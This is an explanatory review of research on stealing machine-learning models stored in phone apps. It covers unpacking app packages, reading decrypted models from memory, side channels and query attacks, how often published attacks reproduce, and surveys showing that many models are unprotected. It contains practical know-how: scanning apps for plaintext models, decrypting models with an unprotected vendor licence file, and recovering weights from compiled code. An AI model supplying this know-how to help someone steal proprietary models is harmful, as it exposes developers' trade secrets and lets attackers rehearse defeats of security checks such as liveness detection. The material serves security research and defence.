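# Do published attacks for extracting on-device AI models reproduce, and do they work on real apps?

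## On-device models and the four ways of extracting them

An on-device model is a trained machine-learning model that a phone, watch or other end-user device stores and runs, so the user's data need not travel to a server. Model extraction means obtaining the model's file, internal design, learned parameters or behaviour without the owner's permission. Security researchers have published dozens of extraction attacks, often with high reported success rates. Do those results hold when someone else runs the attacks, and do the attacks work on apps that people use?

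In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a kind of review paper), Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) reran published attacks and then tried several of them on models from real Android apps. Taking model files out of app packages worked on a large scale. None of the more elaborate attacks they tried produced a usable model from a real app, though some of the reasons have more to do with ageing software than with good security.

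### What is on the device

Apps use on-device models to recognise faces, read identity cards and retouch photos. Operating systems also include models. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) counted 320 model files on one virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, for tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting when to finish charging the battery. Language models have begun to move onto phones too, according to *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes a way to protect them there.

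A model usually reaches the phone inside the app's installation package, or the app downloads it later to keep the package small. Many developers buy a licence from a specialist firm such as SenseTime or Face++ instead of training a model themselves, and build that firm's software, including the model, into their app.

The model file is a fairly complete recipe. It holds the structure of the network, the trained weights, the operations to perform, the format of inputs and outputs, and often extras such as a list of labels. Common formats are .tflite for Google's LiteRT software and .mlmodel for Apple's Core ML. Two of the ingredients matter most to a thief. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers: how many there are, of what type and size, and how they connect. The weights are the numbers that the network learned in training. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*,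 a review of attacks that measure a chip's timing, power draw and radiation, give a small example. One node in the first layer of a network takes three inputs and computes

c₁ = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + b₁

The architecture determines that this node exists, that it has three inputs and where its output goes. Training determines the three weights w and the constant b, called the bias (people often count biases among the weights). Someone needs both the architecture and these trained values to have the complete model, because with the architecture alone they can only build a copy of the network that they still have to train.

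Whether a thief can read the file depends on how the owner stored it. A plaintext model is neither encrypted nor obfuscated. Encryption makes the file unreadable without a key. Obfuscation makes the model hard to understand, for instance by stripping out all the names, but a thief may still be able to run it. Plaintext is common even at a company as large as Apple, where 368 of the 1,137 model files and bundles that Agyemang and colleagues gathered from its firmware and devices exposed learned parameters in plaintext.

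### Why firms do it, and what they stand to lose

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of attacks and defences for AI on phones, that local models keep the user's data on the phone, answer without a round trip to a server, and work offline. The developer also needs less server capacity, because the user's phone does the computing.

The drawback of on-device models is that the owner gives a copy to every customer, including dishonest ones. In much of this research, the attacker is someone who installs the app on their own phone, where they can open files, inspect memory and run the app as often as they like. They seldom need to break into someone else's phone, because their own installation normally contains the same model.

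*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of model protection in Android apps, estimated that stealing a model saves the thief $772,040 in development costs. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the size of the team. One year's pay for five engineers accounts for $725,000, labelling 750,000 images for $9,000, and storage and computing for the remaining $38,040. *TZ-LLM* suggests that developing a language model may cost millions of dollars.

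Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works without contacting the firm's servers, so the firm cannot count the devices using it. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of several apps sharing one licence, including one licence shared by 12 apps. They took this as a sign of illegal use but did not verify each case. Owners protect models as trade secrets, and Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, warn that legal protection of ownership ends once a model leaks.

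The other loss concerns security and depends on how much the attacker knows. An attacker with black-box access can send the model inputs and read its outputs but knows little or nothing else, while one with white-box access also knows the model's internals. Definitions of white-box access vary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge of the training data, which a model file does not contain, so under its definition someone who steals the whole file has only "gray-box" access. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires only full knowledge of the model's internal structure. Research on phones mostly uses this looser sense, in which knowing the architecture and weights is enough.

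White-box access makes it much easier to fool a model. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an image would shift the model's answer, then pick the changes that cause a mistake. Phone formats hinder this because they keep only what the model needs to give answers and leave out what these calculations require. A tool called REOM converts phone models into a form that allows them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, reports that REOM converted 92.6% of 244 phone models from real apps, and that attacks on the models' answers then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks.

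That difference matters most where the model is used for security. Sun and colleagues identified 1,468 apps with on-device models. Of these, 872 used liveness detection, which checks that a live person and not a photograph is in front of the camera. More than 100 apps used on-device models in banking and loan services. With a stolen copy of the model, an attacker can practice fooling the check in private before trying it on the real app.

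### Four routes into one health app

Nayan and colleagues sort extraction attacks by where the attacker gets in. They illustrate the scheme with an example in which Alice wants the model inside a health app and Bob is trying to protect it. The app runs on an Android phone and helps diagnose skin cancer, diabetes and memory problems from sensor readings, including recordings of the heart and brain.

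Alice first downloads the app from Google Play and unpacks it to look for the model file. She finds the file, but Bob has encrypted it.

The app still has to use the model, so a decrypted copy should appear in the phone's memory when the diagnosis runs. Alice starts the app, triggers the diagnosis and searches for that copy. But Bob has moved the model into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of the processor that the rest of the device cannot read. *TZ-LLM* builds on TrustZone, a TEE from the chip designer Arm.

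Now Alice cannot read the model, but she can watch the traffic between the TEE and the rest of the phone. A side channel is information that escapes as a by-product of computing, such as through running time, memory activity, power use or radiation. Different layers take different amounts of time and move different amounts of data, so she can infer something about the network from the pattern of activity. Bob shuffles the data at random to disrupt this pattern.

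Alice's last option is to use the app much as a patient would. She gives it inputs she chooses, records the diagnoses, and trains her own model on the pairs. Bob defends against this with adaptive misinformation, which gives misleading answers to inputs unlike those the model was built for.

Bob, in this thought experiment, is far more diligent than the average developer. Sun and colleagues found that a large minority of apps with on-device models did not protect them at all. Against those apps, Alice needs only the first step. She can also take the routes in any order and combine them. For example, she can learn a model's architecture from a side channel and use it as a starting point for training an imitation.

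| Route | Term used by Nayan and colleagues | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| App-package attack | App-based | Download and unpack the app | The exact model file, usable at once if it is in plaintext |
| Memory attack | Device-based | Run the app on a device and read its memory | The exact model, already decrypted |
| Side-channel attack | Communication-based (most of that group) | Measure timing, memory traffic, power or radiation while the model runs | The architecture, sometimes approximate weights |
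| Query attack | Model-based | Send inputs and read the answers | A substitute model that imitates the target's behaviour |

The boundaries between the groups are somewhat loose. The communication-based group also includes attacks that tamper with memory or read the model's data directly as it travels between components. One attack that reads the data directly reportedly recovered a whole model. For physical side channels, Horváth and colleagues found that every method for recovering weights either extracts the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already knows it. A paper that reports weight recovery may therefore not show how to extract the architecture.

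Query attacks need a different definition of success because the attacker never sees any part of the original. Researchers mostly judge the substitute by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right, and its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, mistakes included. The two can differ. For example, if the target and the substitute each get 90 of 100 images right but fail on different ones, both have an accuracy of 90%, but they disagree on 20 images, so the fidelity is 80%. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while fidelity is more useful to one who wants to rehearse an attack on the original.

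Other reviewers divide the field differently. Huang and colleagues split model stealing into static analysis, dynamic analysis and side channels, which correspond roughly to the first three routes. They classify work that trains substitutes on an app's answers as attacks that fool models, because that work aimed to fool the app. Totals of "model stealing" papers from different reviews are therefore not directly comparable.

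To use even an exact copy of a model, the thief has to know what form of input it expects and what its outputs mean. Nayan and colleagues point out that learning this may require studying the app's code. If the health model turns a heart recording into three unlabelled numbers, Alice has little use for it until she works out what the numbers mean.

### Reproduction and transfer

Reproducing a published attack means getting the paper's reported result again with its own code, models and data. This is easily confused with transfer, which means getting the attack to work on models or devices not tested in the paper, especially those of real apps.

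Nayan and colleagues replicated the published results of DeepSniffer, an attack that infers a network's architecture from memory and bus activity. When they tried it on models from their own collection, it could not work out the sequence of layers because the log files were incompatible with the tool. The attack did not transfer, but this is weak evidence that the models were safe, because the incompatibility prevented a test of whether their memory activity leaks as much as that of the models in the original paper. Failed reproductions can be just as ambiguous, since code sometimes depends on hardware that is no longer available.

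The evidence on whether the attacks reproduce and whether they work on real apps comes largely from four reviews with different scopes. Nayan and colleagues cover all four extraction routes, and only they tried the attacks on models from real apps. Horváth and colleagues cover physical side channels and ran experiments on a commercial accelerator chip. Their general threat model assumes that the attacker is close to the target device, has an identical device to practise on and faces no countermeasures. These are strong assumptions for judging whether the attacks transfer to real apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues use published results to survey attacks and defences for models running on end-user devices.

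Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers to study how researchers evaluate query attacks. Few of the papers stated their assumptions about the attacker, and some that did included no test of the attack under those assumptions. The reviewers had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments, and even then they could compare only a small fraction of the attacks with one another.

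## How many published attacks could be run again

Nayan and colleagues list 25 published extraction attacks. They found code for 10 of them, and reproduced the published results for 8 and failed for 2. They did not run the other 15 because they found no code. The figure of 8 in 25 therefore mostly reflects how often researchers release their code, and is weak evidence of how often the attacks themselves fail.

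### How the team tested the attacks

To find an attack's code, the team checked the paper for a link and searched for its title on the website Papers With Code. If the paper was new, they also asked its authors for the code. If they found no code, they recorded it as unavailable and did not try to rebuild the attack from the paper's description.

The reviewers immediately counted a project as not reproducible if it needed a system or device that was no longer available or maintained. If the problem was more ordinary, such as faulty code, poor documentation or an outdated library, two graduate students in cybersecurity had up to one week to get the project working. If it still did not give the results in the paper, it failed. The review does not specify how close the new numbers had to be to the published ones.

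The table below counts the attacks and defences in the review by route. Where the review lists a work under two routes, the table counts it under the first.

| Route | Attacks | With code | Reproduced | Defences | With code | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App packages | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Side channels and other communication-based | 14 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
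| Queries | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 25 | 10 | 8 | 25 | 18 | 16 |

The memory row has no attacks because both memory attacks in the review also take models out of app packages.

Most of the attacks without code are side-channel attacks, with 11 of the 15 in the communication-based group. In the other groups, 7 of 11 attacks had code, and 6 of those 7 reproduced their published results when run again.

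Code was available for 18 of 25 defences, and 16 reproduced. Part of their advantage over attacks comes from six tools that companies or other industry developers maintain, including Samsung's Knox, which encrypts models, and m2cgen, which turns trained models into ordinary program code. All six worked, as one would expect of software that is used and maintained. It is also unclear what "reproduced" means for a tool like m2cgen, which, unlike an attack paper, comes with no experimental claim to test. Without these six, 12 of 19 defences had code and 10 of the 12 worked. That success rate is close to the attacks' 8 out of 10, so the remaining difference between attacks and defences is how often researchers released code.

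### Why some of the code failed

The two attacks that failed despite having code were DeepRecon and ActiveThief. DeepRecon infers a network's architecture from activity in the processor's cache (a small, fast store of recently used data). ActiveThief is a query attack that takes its inputs from public data. The two defences that failed were Slalom, which splits a network between a TEE and the rest of the machine, and MyTEE, which sets up a TEE on embedded devices that lack the usual hardware for one.

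According to Nayan and colleagues, projects that failed often lacked core parts of the code, linked to models or data that were no longer available, or were incompatible with old packages or newer hardware. Projects more than five years old caused the most problems. The team do not say why each project failed, but their tables and bibliography offer some clues. Among the research projects with code, the only two from 2018, DeepRecon and Slalom, both failed, while 18 of the 20 later ones worked.

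DeepRecon, ActiveThief and Slalom also all use TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, while all four attacks with code written only for its rival PyTorch worked. The choice of library may have contributed to this difference. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, a study of machine-learning papers in security (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), found that the most common obstacle was software packages that had changed or vanished. One of its examples is the first version of TensorFlow, which the standard installer no longer offers, although some code from as late as 2022 still needs it. However, MMGuard, a TensorFlow defence from 2021, worked for Nayan and colleagues, so the library alone does not determine whether code still works.

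The other obstacles in the 2023 study were missing files, poor instructions, special hardware, and code that wasn't designed for repeating the experiments. One project had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its main file was commented out, so it did nothing. Another was supposed to show a performance gain but printed only "DONE!". A third had good instructions but no data, and collecting the data required a $1,000 oscilloscope. This last case is especially relevant to physical side-channel attacks, because if researchers publish their analysis code but not their measurements, another team needs the equipment and the target device before it can start.

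### How far to trust the count

Nayan and colleagues chose papers that they considered important or representative and published no search procedure. Their seven query attacks are a small part of the field, since Oliynyk and colleagues found 47 papers on stealing image classifiers alone. Nayan and colleagues describe a 2016 query attack by Florian Tramèr and colleagues as the first of its kind, but leave it out of their table. Because the 25 attacks in the review were selected this way, their 32% success rate cannot serve as an estimate for all published attacks.

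The search for code also missed the code for one attack. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a model's answers can reveal facts about its architecture and training. The review lists this attack as having no code, but the paper's abstract links to the code, and a 2018 conference poster by Oh and colleagues identifies a public repository. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates that repository to December 2017, more than six years before the review came out. The review team may have overlooked it because they cite a later version, a 2019 book chapter. Counting this attack, at least 11 of the 25 had code, though it is unknown whether the eleventh would have worked.

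There may be other such cases. The team wrote to authors only about new papers, and most of the attacks without code were several years old. For comparison, Olszewski and colleagues also searched the web for each title and checked the authors' websites. In one case they found the code only through a Twitter thread.

Other researchers can also release code after an attack is published. The review found no code for CSI NN, a 2019 attack that recovers a network from its timing and electromagnetic signals. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) have since released code for testing closely related attacks on a network's weights. The code simulates the measurements, so it does not reproduce CSI NN's original experiment, but others can use it to study the method's limits.

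A week may well be too short to set up a hardware attack. But the limit could have changed the result for at most two attacks, DeepRecon and ActiveThief, because the team never tested the 15 for which it had no code. If both had worked after a month of effort, the total would have risen only from 8 to 10. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues released the code for DeepRecon publicly in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, so another team can still try it.

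Ruimin Sun, one of the review's authors, also co-wrote two of the projects it marks as reproduced: the defence ShadowNet and *Mind Your Weight(s)*, whose extraction tool Sun and colleagues had made public. There is no reason to doubt that the code ran, but a group that includes one of the original authors knows things that an outsider would have to work out. Without these two, the review has seven independent reproductions of attacks and 15 of defences.

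DeepSteal flips bits in a device's memory to learn about the weights stored there. The review's table marks it as reproduced, but elsewhere the team say they could not measure its power use because it requires hardware that was unavailable. They may have reproduced only the later part, in which the attacker trains a substitute model using the leaked bits, but the review does not say.

Outsiders can check some of this work using the instructions that accompany the review, in which Nayan and colleagues provide five ready-to-run projects. Three of these are attacks: the app-package tool ModelXRay, DeepSniffer and the query attack ML-Doctor. They estimate that repeating the tests takes about three hours of a person's time and five hours of computing. For the other five successful attacks, readers can rely only on the "yes" reported in the table.

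### How other security research compares

Two larger studies show what to expect when rerunning security research. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) covered machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to security papers of all kinds from four other conferences between 2013 and 2023.

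| Study | Papers | With code | What happened to the code | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayan and colleagues (attacks only) | 25 | 10 (40%) | 80% gave the published results | One week, two people |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 744 | 298 (40%) | 44% ran, 20% gave the published results | One hour to fix problems, 10 hours of training |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 2,009 | 579 (29%) | 35% ran | One hour to fix problems, up to 10 hours of running |

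Extraction attacks come with code as often as machine-learning papers at the leading security conferences do, so the failure to release code is common across the wider field. Side-channel attacks come with code less often, in only 3 of 14 cases.

Where code existed, however, the extraction attacks did four times as well as the papers in the 2023 study. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because if each of the ten attacks had a 20% chance of success, eight or more would succeed only about once in 13,000 tries. The difference in method probably explains much of it. Nayan and colleagues allowed a week instead of an hour, and chose well-known work, whereas Olszewski and colleagues took every paper that met their criteria. The 2023 study also required results within 5% of the published figure. A one-hour limit tests how convenient the code is for a practitioner, but a week is a better test of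 whether a determined person could get it to work, and an attacker who wants a valuable model is more likely to be determined.

In the 2025 study, about 11% of the projects needed equipment or a licence that the team did not have. The team reported these separately from the projects that did not run, whereas the rule used by Nayan and colleagues would have counted some of them as failures. The team also found 56 dead links to code. More than half were in papers from the previous four years, so age is not the only reason that code disappears.

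At the conferences in the 2025 study, the share of papers that came with code rose from about 3% in 2013 to 50% in 2023. Many conferences now have committees that check code and award badges to papers that pass. At one conference, where the committee and the authors spent a month fixing problems together, code that had gone through the process was more likely to run. At another, where authors only handed in their code, Olszewski and colleagues found no clear difference. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that some badges certify only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

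Language models may reduce some of this work. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes tools that automatically built a working software environment for many security papers with runnable code. These tools would help most with outdated libraries, on which the students in the review could spend up to a week, but they would not replace a missing dataset or a discontinued chip. Some evidence also suggests that outdated environments are only a small part of the problem. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) tested code from papers that use language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. Of 18 projects, 10 completed the procedure they described, and repairing the software environment allowed only one more to do so.

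### Software failures and attack failures

When an attack does not work on a new model, the cause is either a software failure or an attack failure. In a software failure, the tool breaks before the attack properly begins, for example because it cannot load the model file. In an attack failure, the tool runs as intended but recovers nothing useful. Only an attack failure is evidence that the model is hard to steal.

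Most of the problems Nayan and colleagues had with real models were software problems, such as DeepSniffer's incompatible log files. ML-Doctor could not load any of the eight real models that seemed suitable because of their format, so the team never learned how well those models would have resisted it. Someone with a strong motive might get past such a problem by converting the file or rewriting part of the tool.

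Qaiss and colleagues studied how well an attacker can work out a network's weights from its power use. They gave their simulated attacker noise-free measurements, which are better than a real attacker could hope for. With 5,000 traces (recordings of the network at work), the attacker could copy a simple eight-layer network and match its accuracy, but even 200,000 traces were not enough to do this for ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The software worked properly and the difficulty came from the method itself, so a better file converter would not help.

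A run that appears to succeed can also be misleading. Chen tried tools for confirming vulnerabilities on software in which the flaw had already been fixed, and in 20 of 30 tests they still reported success. Nayan and colleagues similarly warn that ML-Doctor's accuracy score can look good even if the substitute has not captured what the target does well. They give the example of a target that gives random labels to inputs unlike those it was built for, so the attacker trains the substitute on meaningless labels.

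## Taking model files out of app packages

Taking model files out of app packages is the only one of the four routes that has worked on large numbers of real apps. Nayan and colleagues scanned about 210,000 Android packages and found that nearly half of the model files in them were unencrypted. This share, which they call the attack's "success rate", mostly measures how often owners leave their models unprotected. Unpacking an app takes little skill and yields the model unless the developer has encrypted the file, built it into the program code or kept it out of the package.

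### How a scan finds a model

An Android app comes as a single archive, much like a zip file, which anyone can unpack with free tools such as Apktool. It contains the app's code, its compiled libraries and a folder of assets, where developers usually put their models. A thief who wants one model can look through the folders, but researchers who scan thousands of apps need software that recognises models and tests whether each one is protected.

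Xu, Liu and colleagues built the first tool of this kind for *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018). It searches an app's libraries for text that identifies a machine-learning framework, the software that runs a model. For example, libraries that use TensorFlow contain the text "TF_AllocateTensor". If the tool finds a framework, a second tool tries to read each file in the app's assets folder as a model in one of the formats it supports.

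Sun and colleagues' tool, ModelXRay, uses the same approach but relies less on file names. When they checked 100 apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention, and the most common ending for model files was the uninformative ".bin". ModelXRay therefore also checks folder names, so it still counts an oddly named file in a folder called "models". To avoid false alarms, it ignores very small files, files with endings such as ".jpg", and apps without a machine-learning library.

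It then tests for encryption by calculating the file's entropy, a measure of how random its contents look. A byte can take 256 values. If pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have value i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy ranges from 0, for a file that repeats one byte throughout, to 8, for a file in which all 256 byte values are equally common. Encryption makes data look random, so encrypted models score almost 8. Most unencrypted models scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. Compressed files also score high, so ModelXRay excludes files in known compression formats.

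A low score shows that a file is not encrypted, but a thief may still be unable to run it, because some firms store models in their own formats that standard software cannot read. Xu and colleagues counted such models as encrypted. Sun and colleagues counted a model as protected only if it was encrypted, and treated obfuscated models as unprotected because a thief can still run them. The two surveys could therefore give different figures for the same apps.

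ModelXRay also missed 30 of the 219 apps with machine learning that Sun and colleagues tested, mostly because those apps used frameworks that were not on its list. It raised no false alarms on 219 apps without machine learning. Sun and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 6.8%, which is 30 divided by all 438 apps. The usual calculation divides by only the 219 apps with machine learning and gives 13.7%.

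### What the first surveys found

In September 2018, Xu and colleagues scanned the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of 33 Google Play categories, 16,500 in total. They found 211 that used deep learning, up from 166 three months earlier. They extracted 176 models from 71 of those apps, and suggest that the others hid their models well or downloaded them later. Nayan and colleagues mistakenly describe this result as 211 extracted models.

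They could determine the level of protection for 120 models. Developers had obfuscated 47 of these, 23 of which they had also encrypted, and had left the other 73 (61%) unprotected. Sun and colleagues count only encryption as protection, and by that definition 81% were unprotected.

Sun and colleagues scanned 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 with on-device models. Of these apps, 602 (41%) had unprotected models. The share was 74% on Google Play, 41% on Tencent My App and 34% on 360 Mobile Assistant. Nayan and colleagues quote this range as 34% to 76% of models, but the percentages refer to apps and the highest is 74%. Of 6,522 models, 4,254 were unprotected. Sun and colleagues give this share as 77%, but it works out to 65%.

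More than 79% of apps using SenseTime's framework had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those using TensorFlow or Tencent's NCNN. SenseTime's business is selling models, and its software can encrypt them, so the app developer has less to do. The difference between frameworks may explain part of the gap between the stores.

Another reason was that some vendors were unaware of the risks. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could lead to. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models.

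### The test on 210,000 packages

Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise with ModelXRay on packages from 2020 to 2023 in AndroZoo, a large research archive of Android apps. They found about 16,500 models, many of them duplicates. To remove the duplicates, they compared the files' hashes, short fingerprints that are the same for identical files. This left about 3,000 unique models.

Of all the models, 48.81% were unprotected, compared with 33.83% of the unique models. The rate rose over the four years, which the team found astonishing because the problem was getting much more attention and many more defences were available.

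The team used the same tool for every year, so the rise does not reflect a better attack. Developers may have become more careless, but the mix of apps may also have changed. Sun and colleagues found a 40-percentage-point difference between stores, so a growing share of packages from a store with poorly protected apps could raise the overall rate even if no developer changed anything. Nayan and colleagues do not break their results down by store.

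They call their figures consistent with the earlier range of 34% to 76%, but this compares a share of models with a share of apps. The most comparable earlier figure is from Sun and colleagues, who found 65% of models unprotected. The 48.81% figure is an improvement on that, although the mix of stores could again account for the change.

### Why the unprotected models have more copies

The two percentages also reveal how often apps reuse each kind of model:

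| | All copies | Unique models | Copies per unique model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | about 8,050 | about 1,015 | about 8 |
| Protected | about 8,450 | about 1,985 | about 4 |

An unprotected model therefore appeared in nearly twice as many copies as a protected one. Rounding in the totals does not affect this ratio, which depends only on the percentages.

Some models are probably unprotected because they are public. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) notes that many developers use free models from TensorFlow Hub, a public collection, so the same model can appear in many apps. Developers have little reason to encrypt a file that anyone can download, and the owner loses nothing if someone copies it. Nayan and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,015 unprotected models were public, so the number of thefts that would hurt an owner is unknown.

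Many other models are partly public, because developers often take a public model and train it further on their own data, a method called transfer learning. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe an attack that exploited this by building models similar to those in the apps. It fooled 38 of 53 real apps that used transfer learning. The extra training may be valuable to the developer. It also changes the weights, so the file gets a new hash and counts as a unique model. The files with the most identical copies are therefore more likely to be unmodified public models, or models that a supplier gives to all its customers.

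Counting unique models by hash may also exaggerate the difference. If two developers encrypt the same model with different keys, the files have different hashes and count as two unique models. Protected models could therefore be reused as widely as unprotected ones without this appearing in the counts. The collection may also include several versions of the same app, each with its own copy of the model, but the review does not report how many.

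In the earlier data from Sun and colleagues, by contrast, encrypted models were duplicated more than unprotected ones. Only 22% of encrypted models were unique, and one SenseTime model for liveness detection appeared in 81 apps. Removing duplicates raised the unprotected share from 65% of all models to 74% of unique models in the Chinese stores and 77% on Google Play, whereas in the later data it lowered the share from 49% to 34%. Heavy reuse therefore does not reliably indicate that a model is public or worthless, since some of the most widely copied models in the earlier survey were commercial products used for security.

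### Newer surveys

For *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 63,121 apps from Google Play categories where image recognition is useful, such as medicine, business and education. They found 403 apps with models in Google's .tflite format. Of the 1,366 models in these apps, 1,345 (98%) were unencrypted.

This survey provides stronger evidence than an entropy test that the plaintext files work, because its procedure includes loading each extracted model and running it on random data. However, the team found the models by their file names. A developer who encrypts a model may well rename it too, so the search probably missed more encrypted models than plaintext ones. The survey also covered only one model format and one app store, the one where Sun and colleagues had found the least protection.

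*LLMAID* (2025) summarises a much larger scan, in which Li and colleagues identified 56,682 AI apps among 7,259,232 on AndroZoo. They concluded that developers neither protect their models carefully nor update them regularly. Infrequent updates help a thief because a stolen copy matches the one in use for longer.

| Survey | Packages scanned | What the percentage refers to | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
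| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 | 120 models | 61% (81% if only encryption counts) |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 1,468 apps | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 | 6,522 models | 65% |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 210,000 | about 16,500 models, with copies | 49% |
| Nayan and colleagues | about 210,000 | about 3,000 unique models | 34% |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | 63,121 | 1,366 .tflite models | 98% |

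These surveys differ too much in stores, formats and definitions to show a trend from 2018 to 2025. But even the lowest figure is about a third, so an attacker who would accept any model can easily find one to steal.

### From a copied file to a working model

Sun and colleagues found that more than 81% of the apps contained models that a thief could use directly, because the models ran on common frameworks and took standard inputs such as images.

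Other models are harder to use because the thief does not know what inputs they take. One malware-detection app left its model in plaintext but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features the model takes as input. Sun and colleagues recovered the list by intercepting it as the app decrypted it.

A tool called TIM automates the search for such information in the app's code. It finds the parts that prepare the model's inputs and interpret its outputs, and rebuilds them to run outside the app. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that 47% of the apps tested with TIM were potentially vulnerable to inputs designed to fool their models. Another tool, DeMistify, uses the app's code while the app is running.

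A thief who wants to fool the model or train it further also has to restore the calculations that phone formats leave out. REOM does this by translating the model into ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, removing the parts that prevent these calculations, and converting the result into an ordinary PyTorch model. It needs a plaintext model to start from, so the thief has to obtain one first.

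Huang, Zhang and colleagues found another way to edit such models. They used Google's published description of the .tflite format to read every part of a model and write it to an editable file, which took less than 20 seconds on average for models up to 30 MB. They wanted to add watermarks, hidden marks that let owners prove a model is theirs. In 327 of the 403 apps, the app still worked after they put a watermarked model back into it. Most of the remaining apps either resisted repackaging or had encrypted models that the team could not extract. An attacker could use the same method to tamper with a model.

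### Models compiled into code

A developer can also compile a model into machine code for a particular chip. The compiler merges and rearranges layers to make them run faster, and the model becomes part of a program instead of a file that an attacker can open. The attacker then has to reconstruct the layers and weights from the machine code.

Researchers have become good at recovering models from compiled programs under laboratory conditions. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) presents a tool that did this for 65 programs in 60 hours. For VGG, a large image classifier, it recovered over 100 million weights with either no errors or an error rate below 0.1%, depending on the compiler. But the tool was built for x86, the type of processor in most PCs, and phones generally use Arm chips. Extending it to other processors would first require suitable tools for analysing their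 machine code.

REDLC uses machine learning to recognise which operation each piece of compiled code performs, then rebuilds the network as a model that an attacker can retrain. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report 99% accuracy in recovering 18 common models. That figure presumably refers to smaller units, such as individual operations, because no whole number of models out of 18 gives 99%. Attacks that used the recovered models reduced the targets' accuracy by an average of 88.65%.

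Results are weaker for quantized models, which store their weights with fewer digits to save space. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports tests of a tool on 96 programs compiled from 12 common models. The tool recovered nearly identical models from unquantized programs, but the models it recovered from quantized programs averaged only 72% accuracy. Developers often quantize models for phones. In 2018, Xu and colleagues found that two-thirds of .tflite models were quantized, but only 6% of models across all formats were.

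The strong results for all three tools so far come mainly from well-known models. A developer's own network may contain unusual operations, and these results do not show how well the tools would handle them. It is also unclear how many apps contain compiled models, because a scan for model files cannot find them. Xu and colleagues found 34 apps, or 16% of the total, that used deep learning without any of the frameworks on their list.

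### What encryption achieves

Encrypting an ordinary model file is quick. Nayan and colleagues timed AES, the standard encryption method, on a desktop computer and a Pixel 6 phone, using five real model files from 1 MB to 1,340 MB. On the phone, a 1 MB file took 0.05 seconds to encrypt and 0.02 seconds to decrypt. Only the decryption time matters to the user, since the developer can encrypt the model before releasing the app.

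They estimate that decrypting 2 MB, which they give as the average size of an app package, takes about 0.1 seconds. That size is reasonable for the estimate because the app has to decrypt only the model, and Xu and colleagues found a median model size of 1.6 MB. It seems too small for a whole package, since they found a median of 35.5 MB for apps with deep learning. A delay of 0.1 seconds is too short to explain why so many developers don't encrypt their models.

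Nayan and colleagues suspect that the available protections do not suit most developers. Many, such as Samsung's Knox, work only with one company's products. The few research tools focus on TensorFlow, but only about 7% of the models the team collected were pure TensorFlow models. Developers who use other frameworks may have to set up the encryption and manage the keys themselves.

Encryption also has a basic weakness because the app must be able to decrypt the model. Some apps include the key or licence in the same package as the model. Sun and colleagues found that SenseTime's software checks for a valid licence before it decrypts a model, but that app developers leave the licence file unprotected. A thief can copy the licence and use SenseTime's software to decrypt the model. Even if the key is well hidden, the thief can try to copy the decrypted model from memory while the app runs.

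MMGuard is a defence meant to make a stolen copy of a model useless. It adds an input to the model, and the model gives wrong answers unless it receives a secret token there. This protects the model even after decryption, but the app has to supply the token, so a thief who studies the running app may be able to find it.

Encryption is still worth having because it prevents large-scale theft. A thief can automatically unpack thousands of apps and keep every unencrypted model. To get encrypted models, they usually have to run each app and find the feature that uses the model, which may require an account or a local phone number.

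### Models that arrive after installation

A scan also misses any model that the app downloads after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps, 45 of them on Google Play, that had a machine-learning library but no model. They concluded that these apps must download their models, but some may instead contain a library they never use or a model that the scan failed to recognise. Google's Firebase and Apple's Core ML both support downloading models separately, and developers using other frameworks can add this in a few lines of code.

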